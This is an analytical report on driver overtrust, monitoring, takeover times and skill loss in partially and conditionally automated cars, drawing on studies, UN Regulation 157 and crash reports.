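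The clearest evidence that drivers can watch without expecting to act comes from a test track in Sweden. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed two experiments that Victor and colleagues published in 2018. Several of the researchers worked for Volvo Cars. Seventy-six people each supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. They believed the Volvo was driving itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. A test leader sent reminders to anyone who looked away too long or too often.

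Then the car ahead swerved aside and revealed an object in the lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, about 60 metres and 3 seconds away. It had been briefly visible some seconds earlier, before the lead car hid it. The Volvo neither braked nor warned. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) reports that 21 drivers hit the object and 55 did not.

The drivers had just enough room to stop. At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² after one second needs about 43 metres to stop, or about 62 metres after waiting two seconds. Drivers could also steer round the object, but an extra second spent waiting for the car to act could determine whether they hit it.

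Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although they had been told otherwise and their training had mentioned objects in the lane as a reason to intervene. About seven in ten of them had shown low visual attention during the preceding half hour, but an unusually fixed gaze on the road ahead was also associated with crashing. Some drivers hit the object while looking towards it, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

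Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation. However, they gave that rating after the event, and a driver who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say that the car should have stopped. Their behaviour is better evidence than their ratings. They reacted later than the other drivers at every step, from the first sign of surprise to braking.

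In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using Level 2 made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers, and came closer to a collision, in the three events that turned into real hazards. They did not consistently take longer to look at the hazards. The only significant difference in first glances involved a pedestrian who turned out to be harmless, and the researchers suspected it was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to occur largely between seeing a hazard and acting on it, though some of it may be the time hands-off drivers need to reach the wheel.

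Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, found that people who trusted an automated vehicle more tended to be less aware of what was happening around them. This correlation could arise because trusting people watch less, or because people who have noticed less see no reason for distrust. Both happen if trust and inattention reinforce each other in a loop.

### How drivers change over a month

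A half-hour session on a test track can't show how trust develops in ordinary use. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering. Cameras recorded how often drivers used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled objects. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately.

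The table gives the percentage of time that drivers spent on such activities on motorways and similar roads.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, and two weeks later they were less careful. This seems to fit the loop closely, but the later figures come from very little driving. In the second half of the study, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a combined one hour of the analysed driving, and those in group B for about 36 minutes. With so little data, one long distraction by a single driver, such as eating, could change the percentages considerably.

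Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable, and they show no significant growth in distraction. Its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. This might count against a gradual loop, or the loop might have finished early. In the first two weeks, group C's drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist, compared with about ten minutes in group A. If trust grows with hours of use, two-week periods are a crude way to track it.

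Drivers may also choose Pilot Assist when the road is easy, or switch it on because they want to eat, so some of the difference between automated and manual driving may come from when they use it. But automatic steering also seems to matter. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports an earlier analysis of drivers in the same model of Volvo. Drivers using adaptive cruise control alone were less likely to disengage than when they drove manually, and this changed little over time. Drivers using cruise control still have to steer, which is hard to do for long without looking at the road. IIHS also ran the later study, with researchers at MIT.

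### Names, advertising and instruction

Some drivers trust the car too much before they have driven it. According to Streetsblog's *How automakers can stop humans from over relying on automated safety tech* (2022), Tesla began selling "Full Self Driving" in 2020 while warning customers in the fine print of the owner's manual not to trust the technology too much. Streetsblog is an advocacy outlet, but the name plainly overstates what a Level 2 feature does. Researchers use the term *autonowashing* for presenting driver assistance as closer to self-driving than it is. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, list it among the causes of overtrust.

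The effect of a system's name is harder to measure. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports an IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. The share willing to do something other than drive while using the system was 53 per cent for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Autopilot" surely suggests more automation than "Super Cruise", yet its users were less willing. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may affect their expectations more than any brand name. The three brands also attract different customers, so the survey can't isolate the effect of names or any other factor.

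Instruction may matter in a similar way. In the Boston study, the training for groups A and B stressed the limits of the automation, while the training for group C stressed its benefits. Group C then used the automation more and was much more distracted while using it. Training may not be the only cause, because group C also had newer software and drove more than twice as many hours. Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the team could not tell whether the software changes explained the differences.

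Teaching people about the limits of automation is still worth doing. Casner (2019), in *What Do We Tell Drivers*, points to aviation, where pilots now routinely learn how people and automation affect each other, and where crash rates are historically low. But airlines changed many other things over the same period, and pilots train for far longer than a car dealer's demonstration lasts. A briefing may achieve little by itself. Of the 76 Swedish drivers, 60 had detailed classroom instruction shortly before the drive, and many drivers still waited for the car to act. Instruction can correct a mistaken belief about the system without changing what the driver expects after it has made no mistakes for half an hour.

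### What driver monitoring can detect

Drivers may not notice their own inattention, so carmakers try to detect it for them. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues stress in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024) that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. Monitoring systems instead infer engagement from the driver's hands, head or eyes.

| Sensor | What it registers | What it can miss |
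|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering | Force on the wheel | A driver who nudges the wheel while reading, or who holds it too lightly to register |
| Touch sensor in the wheel rim | Contact with the wheel | A driver who holds the wheel and looks elsewhere |
| Camera on the face | Direction of the head or eyes | A driver who looks at the road while thinking of something else or expecting the car to act |

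Halin and colleagues also hold that a driver's involvement can only be estimated. One approach they discuss, the theory of *minimum required attention*, counts drivers as attentive if they take in enough information for the situation, whatever else they are doing. By that standard, a sip of coffee on an empty road is harmless, while a two-second glance at a screen near a junction may be too long. A fixed timer would apply the same limit on both roads. To apply the theory properly, a car would have to estimate how much attention the road requires, even where its own perception is weakest.

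Torque sensors can also fail to detect a careful driver's hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people with no experience of Level 2 systems who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied on steering torque to monitor drivers and did not use the cabin camera. When only the first reminder appeared and the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel in 52 per cent of cases. A Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to get the car to detect his or her hands without accidentally switching Autopilot off. The sensors also made the opposite error in 126 cases in the month-long study, when drivers silenced a reminder by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

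Reminders changed drivers' behaviour. Autopilot first showed a silent visual message, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. The study recorded 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles.

| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

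Drivers learned how long they could ignore the road, used that time, and responded before the warnings became unpleasant. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. But around the first-stage reminders, drivers' share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities.

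The silent stage could last about 15 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h covers roughly 460 metres. The driver may well look at the road during some of that time, but from the drivers' point of view, the system hardly penalised the first 15 seconds of inattention.

Mueller and colleagues conclude, fairly hopefully, that drivers who can learn the rules of a lax system could also learn those of a strict one. This is plausible, but the study had no group without reminders, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without them. The researchers also coded behaviour only in the seconds around each reminder. Drivers may have watched more or less closely during the rest of the trip.

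A stricter camera with a shorter timer would probably reduce long glances at a phone, but it would not have detected the problem in the Swedish drivers who were looking ahead. It may be more useful to show those drivers what the automation is about to do, for example with a display that indicates whether the car has detected the object in front. Such a display could also add to overreliance if drivers started watching it instead of the road.

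### Whether Level 2 prevents crashes

A driver who watches less might still be safer overall if the automation prevents enough crashes caused by tired or distracted people. The evidence for crash avoidance features is good. Reagan and colleagues cite repeated findings, including work by the insurers' Highway Loss Data Institute, that cars with these features crash significantly less than cars without them. But these features act briefly in an emergency and leave the driver with all the usual work.

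There is no comparable result for Level 2. Mueller and colleagues class it as a convenience feature and wrote in September 2024 that its net safety benefit still needed assessment. This does not show that Level 2 is harmful.

It would be hard to tell from insurance claims how Level 2 affects crash rates, because people use it for only a small part of their driving. In the Boston study, drivers had Pilot Assist on for about 23 per cent of the hours analysed, all of which were on motorways and similar roads. Those roads carry about a third of the miles driven in the United States, so if those drivers are typical, Level 2 covers about 8 per cent of all miles. If crashes were spread evenly over all miles, halving the crash rate on that 8 per cent would reduce total crashes by only about 4 per cent. Crashes are probably rarer per mile on motorways, which would make the effect smaller.

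To distinguish a 4 per cent difference from chance, an insurer would need roughly 5,000 claims from cars with the feature and as many from cars without it. The two groups would also have to be alike in every other respect, but they seldom are. Cars with Level 2 usually have emergency braking too, which may account for any reduction in claims. Harm could be equally hard to detect, because total claims would rise by only about 4 per cent even if Level 2 raised the crash rate by half whenever it was on. A useful study would record which functions were running before each crash and compare crashes per mile with the system on and off on similar roads.

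### Overtrust at Level 3

At Level 3 the driver becomes a user who is allowed to look away from the road, which changes how to interpret much of the evidence from Level 2. A monitoring system should check whether the user is awake, in the seat and able to notice a takeover request, rather than require eyes on the road.

The Swedish result doesn't apply directly to Level 3 either. Those drivers had to notice the obstacle without a prompt, whereas a Level 3 system is supposed to handle the obstacle or prompt the driver to take over in time. But the result is relevant when the system fails to detect that it can't handle the obstacle, because a Level 3 user who happens to look up and see a stopped car has even more reason than a Level 2 driver to assume the automation will brake.

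The misleading effect of experience carries over most clearly to Level 3. The Level 3 user relies on the request to take over as well as on the driving, and so can overestimate how much warning the request will give. Suppose that 19 requests in 20 allow ten seconds or more and the other allows only four. A user who has answered ten requests has a 60 per cent chance of never having had a short one, and may reasonably have formed habits that need ten seconds, such as working on a laptop with the seat pushed back. If requests come once in 20 trips, it takes about 200 trips to receive ten.

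Users can also misjudge the conditions in which the system works. Someone who has used a Level 3 feature on every dry commute for months may assume that it works just as well in fog. They may take the absence of a takeover request as confirmation, but the system may not have detected the fog.

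## Handing control back to the driver at Level 3

A Level 3 user who gets used to activities that require ten seconds' warning before taking over will sooner or later get less. How much the shorter warning matters depends on what the user has to do between hearing the takeover request and driving safely.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 95 km/h (26.4 metres per second) while its user writes an email on a phone. The lane markings ahead have worn away, so the car issues a takeover request. The times below are invented and describe a fairly quick user.

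| Time after the request | The user | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hears the chime | 0 m |
| 0.7 s | Looks up at the road | 18 m |
| 2.0 s | Has dropped the phone and holds the wheel | 53 m |
| 2.7 s | Steers or brakes for the first time | 71 m |
| 6 s | Has checked the mirrors and understands the scene | 158 m |
| 15 s | Steers steadily, without overcorrecting | 396 m |

The steps in taking back control overlap, and drivers often hold the wheel before they know why. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the takeover request.

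Most researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first steering or braking input, because the car's own sensors record it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, use a common threshold, counting a steering wheel angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10 per cent as the driver's first conscious input. But a driver can turn the wheel that far without having noticed a lorry in the next lane.

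The driver's first steering input may also be poor. If it leaves the car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, the car drifts sideways at about 0.46 metres per second when travelling at about 95 km/h. Unless the driver corrects it, a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane will cross the line in less than two seconds, or in about 1.35 seconds at 130 km/h. The driver may be looking in a mirror during that time.

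A very short takeover time can be a sign of a dangerous response. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under time pressure or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering sharply.

### What 129 studies measured

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Differences in conditions account for much of the spread. Drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign in one experiment, and nearly 20 seconds to take over in another that gave them a 60-second countdown.

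The most useful figures come from studies that changed one condition and kept the rest the same.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Visual request alone, against one with sound | +1.41 s |
| Long time budget, against a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device, against none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free, against no task | +0.29 s |
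| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for visual requests come from five or fewer studies each.

The *time budget* is the time between the request and the point where the system reaches its limit. Drivers with a longer budget take longer to take over. Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 review of 25 studies, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. Designers should want them to do this, so a low average takeover time is a poor design target. However, Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that if the budget is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

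Most of the pooled average response times are probably shorter than they would be in ordinary use. In 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time, whereas an owner may go months between urgent requests. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, who would have crashed. However, people may respond more slowly in a simulator than on a road because nothing in a simulator can hurt them, and only five of the studies used a real car.

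Road data show shorter takeover times. Liang and colleagues report on 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, with an overall average of about 1.14 seconds and averages by manufacturer from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Records of this kind usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so they are of little use in predicting how quickly someone writing an email would take over.

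Averages also hide the slow responses that cause crashes. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that a few people take far longer than the rest. As an illustration, assume a log-normal distribution, a standard skewed curve, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. About one driver in 16 would then need more than 5.5 seconds to make a first input, and one in 370 would need more than 10. (A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and spread would put fewer than two in a million above 10 seconds.)

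Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, or about 10, to take back control. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe time budget because they can't tell from their data how often the extreme cases occur.

### The rules in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

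If the system can predict that it will have to hand back control, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover request early enough that the car could stop before the exit without the driver's help. For unplanned events, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time after the request | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal with sound or vibration; the car's screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving |
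| By 4 s | A stronger warning that includes vibration or another signal the user can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | A minimal risk manoeuvre, if the user has not taken over |

The system keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it must not stop the car during these ten seconds unless the situation requires it. In the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The regulation is stricter than SAE's definition of Level 3, which doesn't require such a manoeuvre.

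The regulation also requires more than a first input as proof that somebody is driving. When a user responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system hands over control only once it confirms that the user is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check still can't establish whether the user has understood the scene. The rule about screens has a gap too, because it covers only displays built into the car. The car cannot switch off a phone, and in the pooled studies a handheld device caused one of the longest delays.

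If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre at once, without waiting for the user. It must brake fully if necessary, and it may also swerve. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, which would rule out the 65 mph exception in Ford's cruise control.

### An obstacle first seen at 200 metres

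The emergency rules are necessary because a car travels far in ten seconds. Suppose the sensors first detect a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead.

| Speed | Time to reach it without braking | Distance covered in 10 s | The same, plus a stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 12.0 s | 167 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 7.6 s | 264 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 5.5 s | 361 m | 524 m |

At 60 km/h, the car could issue a request, wait the full ten seconds, brake gently and stop almost exactly at the obstacle. At 130 km/h, it would reach the obstacle about four and a half seconds before the wait ended. Even a user who made a first input after 2.7 seconds would have less than three seconds left to understand the scene and act.

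The system therefore has to deal with sudden obstacles itself, and the regulation sets minimum sensor ranges on that basis. At 130 km/h the sensors must reliably detect objects 150 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres. The remaining 20 metres or so give the software about half a second to react, which is too little time for a person reading a phone to do anything useful.

On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 130 km/h takes 217 metres, much more than the minimum range. The regulation therefore requires the system to reduce its speed to match the visibility and the grip. With a range of 150 metres and the same half-second, the system would have to slow to about 100 km/h. The user's safety therefore depends on how well the car estimates the condition of the road.

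### When the request does not come or nobody answers

The United Nations text requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control. For an unplanned event, however, the system has to warn the driver only once it detects the event, so if it misses a bank of fog, the ten seconds never begin. The system must continuously check its own sensor range, which should catch some of these cases. This check won't catch cases where the software misunderstands a clearly visible object, like the towed pickup in Phoenix.

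A sleeping user is easier to detect, though it can take a while. The system must treat the user as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, have indicated otherwise within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, which may last 15 seconds before it has to become a takeover request. In the slowest case that the rules permit, the sequence for a user who falls asleep at 130 km/h is

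30 s + 15 s + 10 s + 9 s = 64 s,

where the last 9 seconds are the braking. The car would cover a little over 2 kilometres. This is acceptable as long as the system can drive for that minute. It is much worse if a severe failure occurs in the first 30 seconds, while the system still counts the sleeper as available. The car may then start to stop immediately, but the regulation concedes that it may no longer meet the other requirements.

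### Mode confusion

An awake user can still be wrong about whether they or the system is driving. Users can easily mistake Level 2 for Level 3, because a Level 2 car also steers and keeps its distance, and the two modes feel the same for long stretches.

For this reason, the regulation forbids a Level 3 system from switching itself to a lesser mode that still steers or controls speed. When the system switches off, the driver has to do everything, though safety functions such as emergency braking stay active and a little steering support may remain while it fades out. The driver is less likely to overlook this abrupt change than a gradual one. The car must also show the mode near the driver's line of sight, and sound a warning when the system switches off unless an audible takeover request came first.

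A driver can still switch on Level 2 deliberately after roadworks and forget ten minutes later which level is on. A Level 2 monitoring camera offers some protection, since it triggers a warning when the driver starts to read, but with a 5-second timer like Ford's, a car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres before the first warning.

Drivers can also make the opposite error and believe they have taken over when the system is still driving. After a takeover request, a driver might hold the wheel but look down at the message on the dashboard. The system does not detect an attentive driver, so it stays on. If this continues for ten seconds, the car may begin braking to a standstill in moving traffic while the driver thinks they are in control. Pressing a pedal or steering firmly would override the system, but a surprised driver may need a moment to realize this.

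### A stop in a live lane

The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, and a system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. Dense traffic, a missing hard shoulder or a failed sensor may leave the car standing in its own lane, and it must then stay there until somebody moves it manually.

The two Ford Mach-Es in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit cars that were stationary in a traffic lane, as a Level 3 car may be after a minimal risk manoeuvre. One manufacturer's minimal risk manoeuvre can therefore be the triggering condition for a hazard in another manufacturer's Level 2 car, even though each system follows its own specification. Hazard lights help only if the driver behind is watching the road.

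Even if unanswered requests are rare, they could produce a steady number of such stops. Suppose that 100,000 cars each issue two requests a day, that users fail to answer one in 10,000, and that one stop in five ends in a live lane. Four cars a day would then be stationary in moving traffic. The stops are justified because driving on with nobody in charge would be worse, but the "minimal risk" that remains can still be considerable.

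### When the driver overrides the car

A driver can also take control from the system without being asked to. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicate that he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on at more than 70 mph.

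It is unclear what the system was still doing by then. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that the acceleration disabled it. But the criminal complaint quoted in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* describes the pedal as a way to go faster while staying in self-driving mode. If the software was still steering, the driver was using the pedal to set a speed too high for any steering to work. A car that can manage 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration has to slow to about 20 mph to take a corner with a radius of 10 metres.

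The reason for the acceleration is also unknown. The driver told medical staff he had switched on self-driving and then "passed out". According to the complaint, hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla. FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) reports the family's claim that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or suffered "sudden unintended acceleration".

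Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, writes that the findings suggest the self-driving software was not to blame. This seems a fair reading of the acceleration itself, if the recorded pedal position reflects a foot on the pedal. A driver who pressed the accelerator while meaning to brake would leave much the same data, though nobody has shown that this happened. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

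UN Regulation 157 shows how designers might limit this kind of override, although it covers neither Level 2 systems nor residential streets. A firm press on the accelerator triggers a takeover request, but the press must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input, but it doesn't have to. This is perhaps because the software can also be wrong. For example, a car might mistake a level-crossing barrier for a wall when the driver needs to accelerate off the tracks.

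### Whether Level 3 is workable

Carmakers disagree about whether to sell Level 3 systems, and they often mix safety arguments with commercial ones. A February 2026 Reuters report, carried by TimesLIVE, describes both sides.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says the main technical difficulty is that the system has to detect that it needs a person, warn them and keep driving until they take over, which he estimates takes at least six seconds. He would rather see Level 4 in a range of conditions wide enough to be useful. The UN rules strengthen his case, because a car that can drive for ten more seconds, avoid obstacles and then stop by itself already does most of what Level 4 requires, and the user contributes little in an emergency.

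Defenders of Level 3 can answer that the user is there to handle slower problems, such as driving through roadworks or leaving the motorway. Most people can do that with a long warning. Doug Field, who runs Ford's electric vehicle and software work, argues mainly from convenience, saying that such systems can start saving drivers time immediately, which isn't evidence that they are safe.

The safety argument for Level 3 is strongest in slow motorway traffic, where the 200-metre example just about works even if the driver does not respond. But buyers have found Level 3 least worth paying for in those conditions. According to S&P Global, the German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's system later reached 95 km/h in Germany. Only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech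 Republic, have put the 130 km/h rules into national law.

| Company | Position on Level 3 in 2026 | Reason or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Halted in the US; expected to leave the S-Class and EQS; upgraded version planned in a few years | Weak demand for a system with narrow limits |
| BMW | Leaving the 7 Series | Not enough demand to make a profit |
| Stellantis | Shelved in 2025 | Cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand |
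| Ford | Planned for 2028 | Certain highways, at extra cost |
| General Motors | Planned for 2028 | First in the Cadillac Escalade IQ |
| Volkswagen | Planned for the second half of 2027 | Customer cars in China |

The dates for Ford and General Motors come from another Reuters report in TimesLIVE, and Volkswagen's comes from Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. China's government first cleared a car with Level 3 capability in December 2025, but S&P Global says that China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3. Keeping their hands on the wheel should save drivers one step in a takeover, although the Swedish test-track drivers who had to do this responded no better than the others.

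Neither Mercedes-Benz nor BMW attributed its withdrawal to crashes or failed takeovers. The published reasons are commercial, so neither the withdrawals nor the plans for 2028 are good evidence of whether Level 3 is safe. Development costs help explain the caution, since a McKinsey survey cited in the TimesLIVE report estimates that a Level 3 highway system costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Liability is harder to classify as purely commercial, because a manufacturer that has to pay for crashes will worry about how many to expect as well as about unclear law.

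There isn't enough road data to settle the dispute yet. S&P Global says the early systems "work technically" but gives no crash rates, and no carmaker or regulator appears to have published any that can be compared with Waymo's figures for driverless taxis. The fleets are also too small to provide much evidence. If 10,000 cars each drove 1,000 miles a year at Level 3, they would need 30 years without a fatal crash to demonstrate a fatal crash rate below one per 100 million miles.

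Takeovers are far more frequent than crashes and would provide evidence sooner. With one request every 20 miles, the same cars would make 500,000 requests a year. If no takeover failed in that year, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about six in a million fail. UN Regulation 157 already requires each car to log its takeover requests, overrides, emergency manoeuvres and minimal risk manoeuvres, though access to the logs depends on national law. Researchers could use the logs to count unanswered requests, but they could time a three-second takeover only roughly, because the timestamps need only be accurate to within a second.

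## Whether automation erodes the skill needed to take over

One of Bainbridge's ironies of automation is that the person who has to step in when the machine fails has stopped practising. The idea that drivers lose skill this way is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from drivers. Researchers can use logs of takeover requests to measure how often people respond, but not how well they would drive after years in which the car did most of the driving.

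### Which skills, and how quickly

A driver who takes over has to steer and brake, scan the road for hazards, and judge what the automation is doing. Automation takes away practice at steering and braking, and at scanning too if the driver stops watching. But drivers don't learn to judge the automation by driving manually, and years of using a system could make them better at it.

Drivers can lose awareness of the traffic within minutes, while their skill may erode over years. A driver with thirty years' experience who has spent forty minutes reading email still has the skill to drive, but doesn't know that there is a lorry in the next lane and needs a few seconds to look around. A driver who has let the car handle nearly every motorway trip for five years could be watching closely and still misjudge a gap or brake too hard on a wet bend. A longer warning helps the first driver a lot but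 the second only a little, and practice mainly helps the second.

Researchers sometimes use one term for both loss of awareness and loss of skill. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) review research on people and automation for designers of business processes. They write that people become less aware of their situation and less likely to take over, and call this "skill decay". They also describe a vicious circle in which people who can no longer take over depend on the automation even more. But this circle requires a loss of ability, because a lapse of awareness ends soon after the driver looks up.

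To measure long-term skill loss, researchers would have to test alert drivers who drive by hand from the start of a trip, then retest them after a year or more of using automation and compare them with similar drivers who did not use it. A takeover experiment that lasts an afternoon can measure only the short-term effect of automation.

### Evidence from driving

*You never forget how to drive* (Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues, 2016) examines how drivers gain and lose skill as automated vehicles arrive. A later paper on the same problem, *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018), reports an online study in which initial learning seemed to matter more than later loss of skill.

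This line of research relied heavily on people's own accounts. A questionnaire in SECAN-Lab's *Driver Questionniares* was meant to compare experienced drivers with people who had returned to driving after a long break, and find out which skills disappear and when. In scilog's *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver*, Alexander Meschtscherjakov of the University of Salzburg, a co-author of the 2016 paper, says people who had not driven for a while felt fairly sure of the traffic rules. They were less confident about reacting to danger, and felt uncomfortable overtaking a lorry, for example.

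Confidence is a poor measure of skill. A break from driving also differs from using automation, because the owner of a Level 3 car still drives by hand in town. Direct tests of lapsed drivers can be very small. Wheels Within Wales' *Use it or lose it* reports a simulator test by TRL, a British transport research organisation, in which a person who had not driven for eight years did worse than an occasional driver and a regular driver. With only three participants, the result could reflect individual differences unrelated to practice.

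For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users who had driven with Autopilot for 27 months on average. Of these, 19 described losing skill or feeling uncomfortable in ordinary cars. The interviewers had asked about benefits and risks in general, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

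Most of the published quotations, though, describe discomfort rather than worse driving. One user found a friend's car so frightening that they did not dare look away from the road. Another felt out of control when coasting downhill in a car without a Tesla's regenerative braking, which slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, but that has more to do with the motor than with Autopilot. The quotation closest to the claim comes from a driver who "used to be very comfortable driving on my own" and now feels uneasy when taking over.

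Thirty-one users said they were better able to take over when using the unfinished "Beta" version of Full Self-Driving because it made so many mistakes. One reported 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. This probably reflects readiness more than skill, and no carmaker would choose to keep drivers ready through frequent mistakes.

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the newest and best-controlled driving study here, put 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half of them learned to drive a racing circuit. Each drove two laps alone, two practice laps and then two more laps alone. During practice, one group had software that blended its steering and pedal inputs with the driver's, with an 80 per cent weight on the software's inputs. A second group practised without help, and a third used a new method designed to teach.

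The drivers with ordinary blended help improved their unassisted lap times the least, about a fifth as much as those taught with the new method. Drivers who practised alone gained the most speed, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people with blended help may credit their own wrong inputs for the good result. For example, a driver who turns too late and still gets round the bend may conclude that turning late works.

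Each group had only ten people, and the sessions lasted about an hour. The experiment also measured how fast people learn a skill rather than how fast they lose one. A Level 3 user makes no inputs, so has nothing to misattribute or practise.

None of these studies tested the same drivers before and after months of using automation. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) commissioned the Technical University of Munich to investigate whether automation could erode driving skill. BASt's *Driving skills and vehicle automation* (2019) reports mainly a need for more research. Judging by the studies above, that need remains.

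### Evidence from airline pilots

Researchers have studied skill loss for longer in aviation than in driving. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, had them stop flying completely and tested them four months later. They could still control the aircraft surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures, sense of position and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

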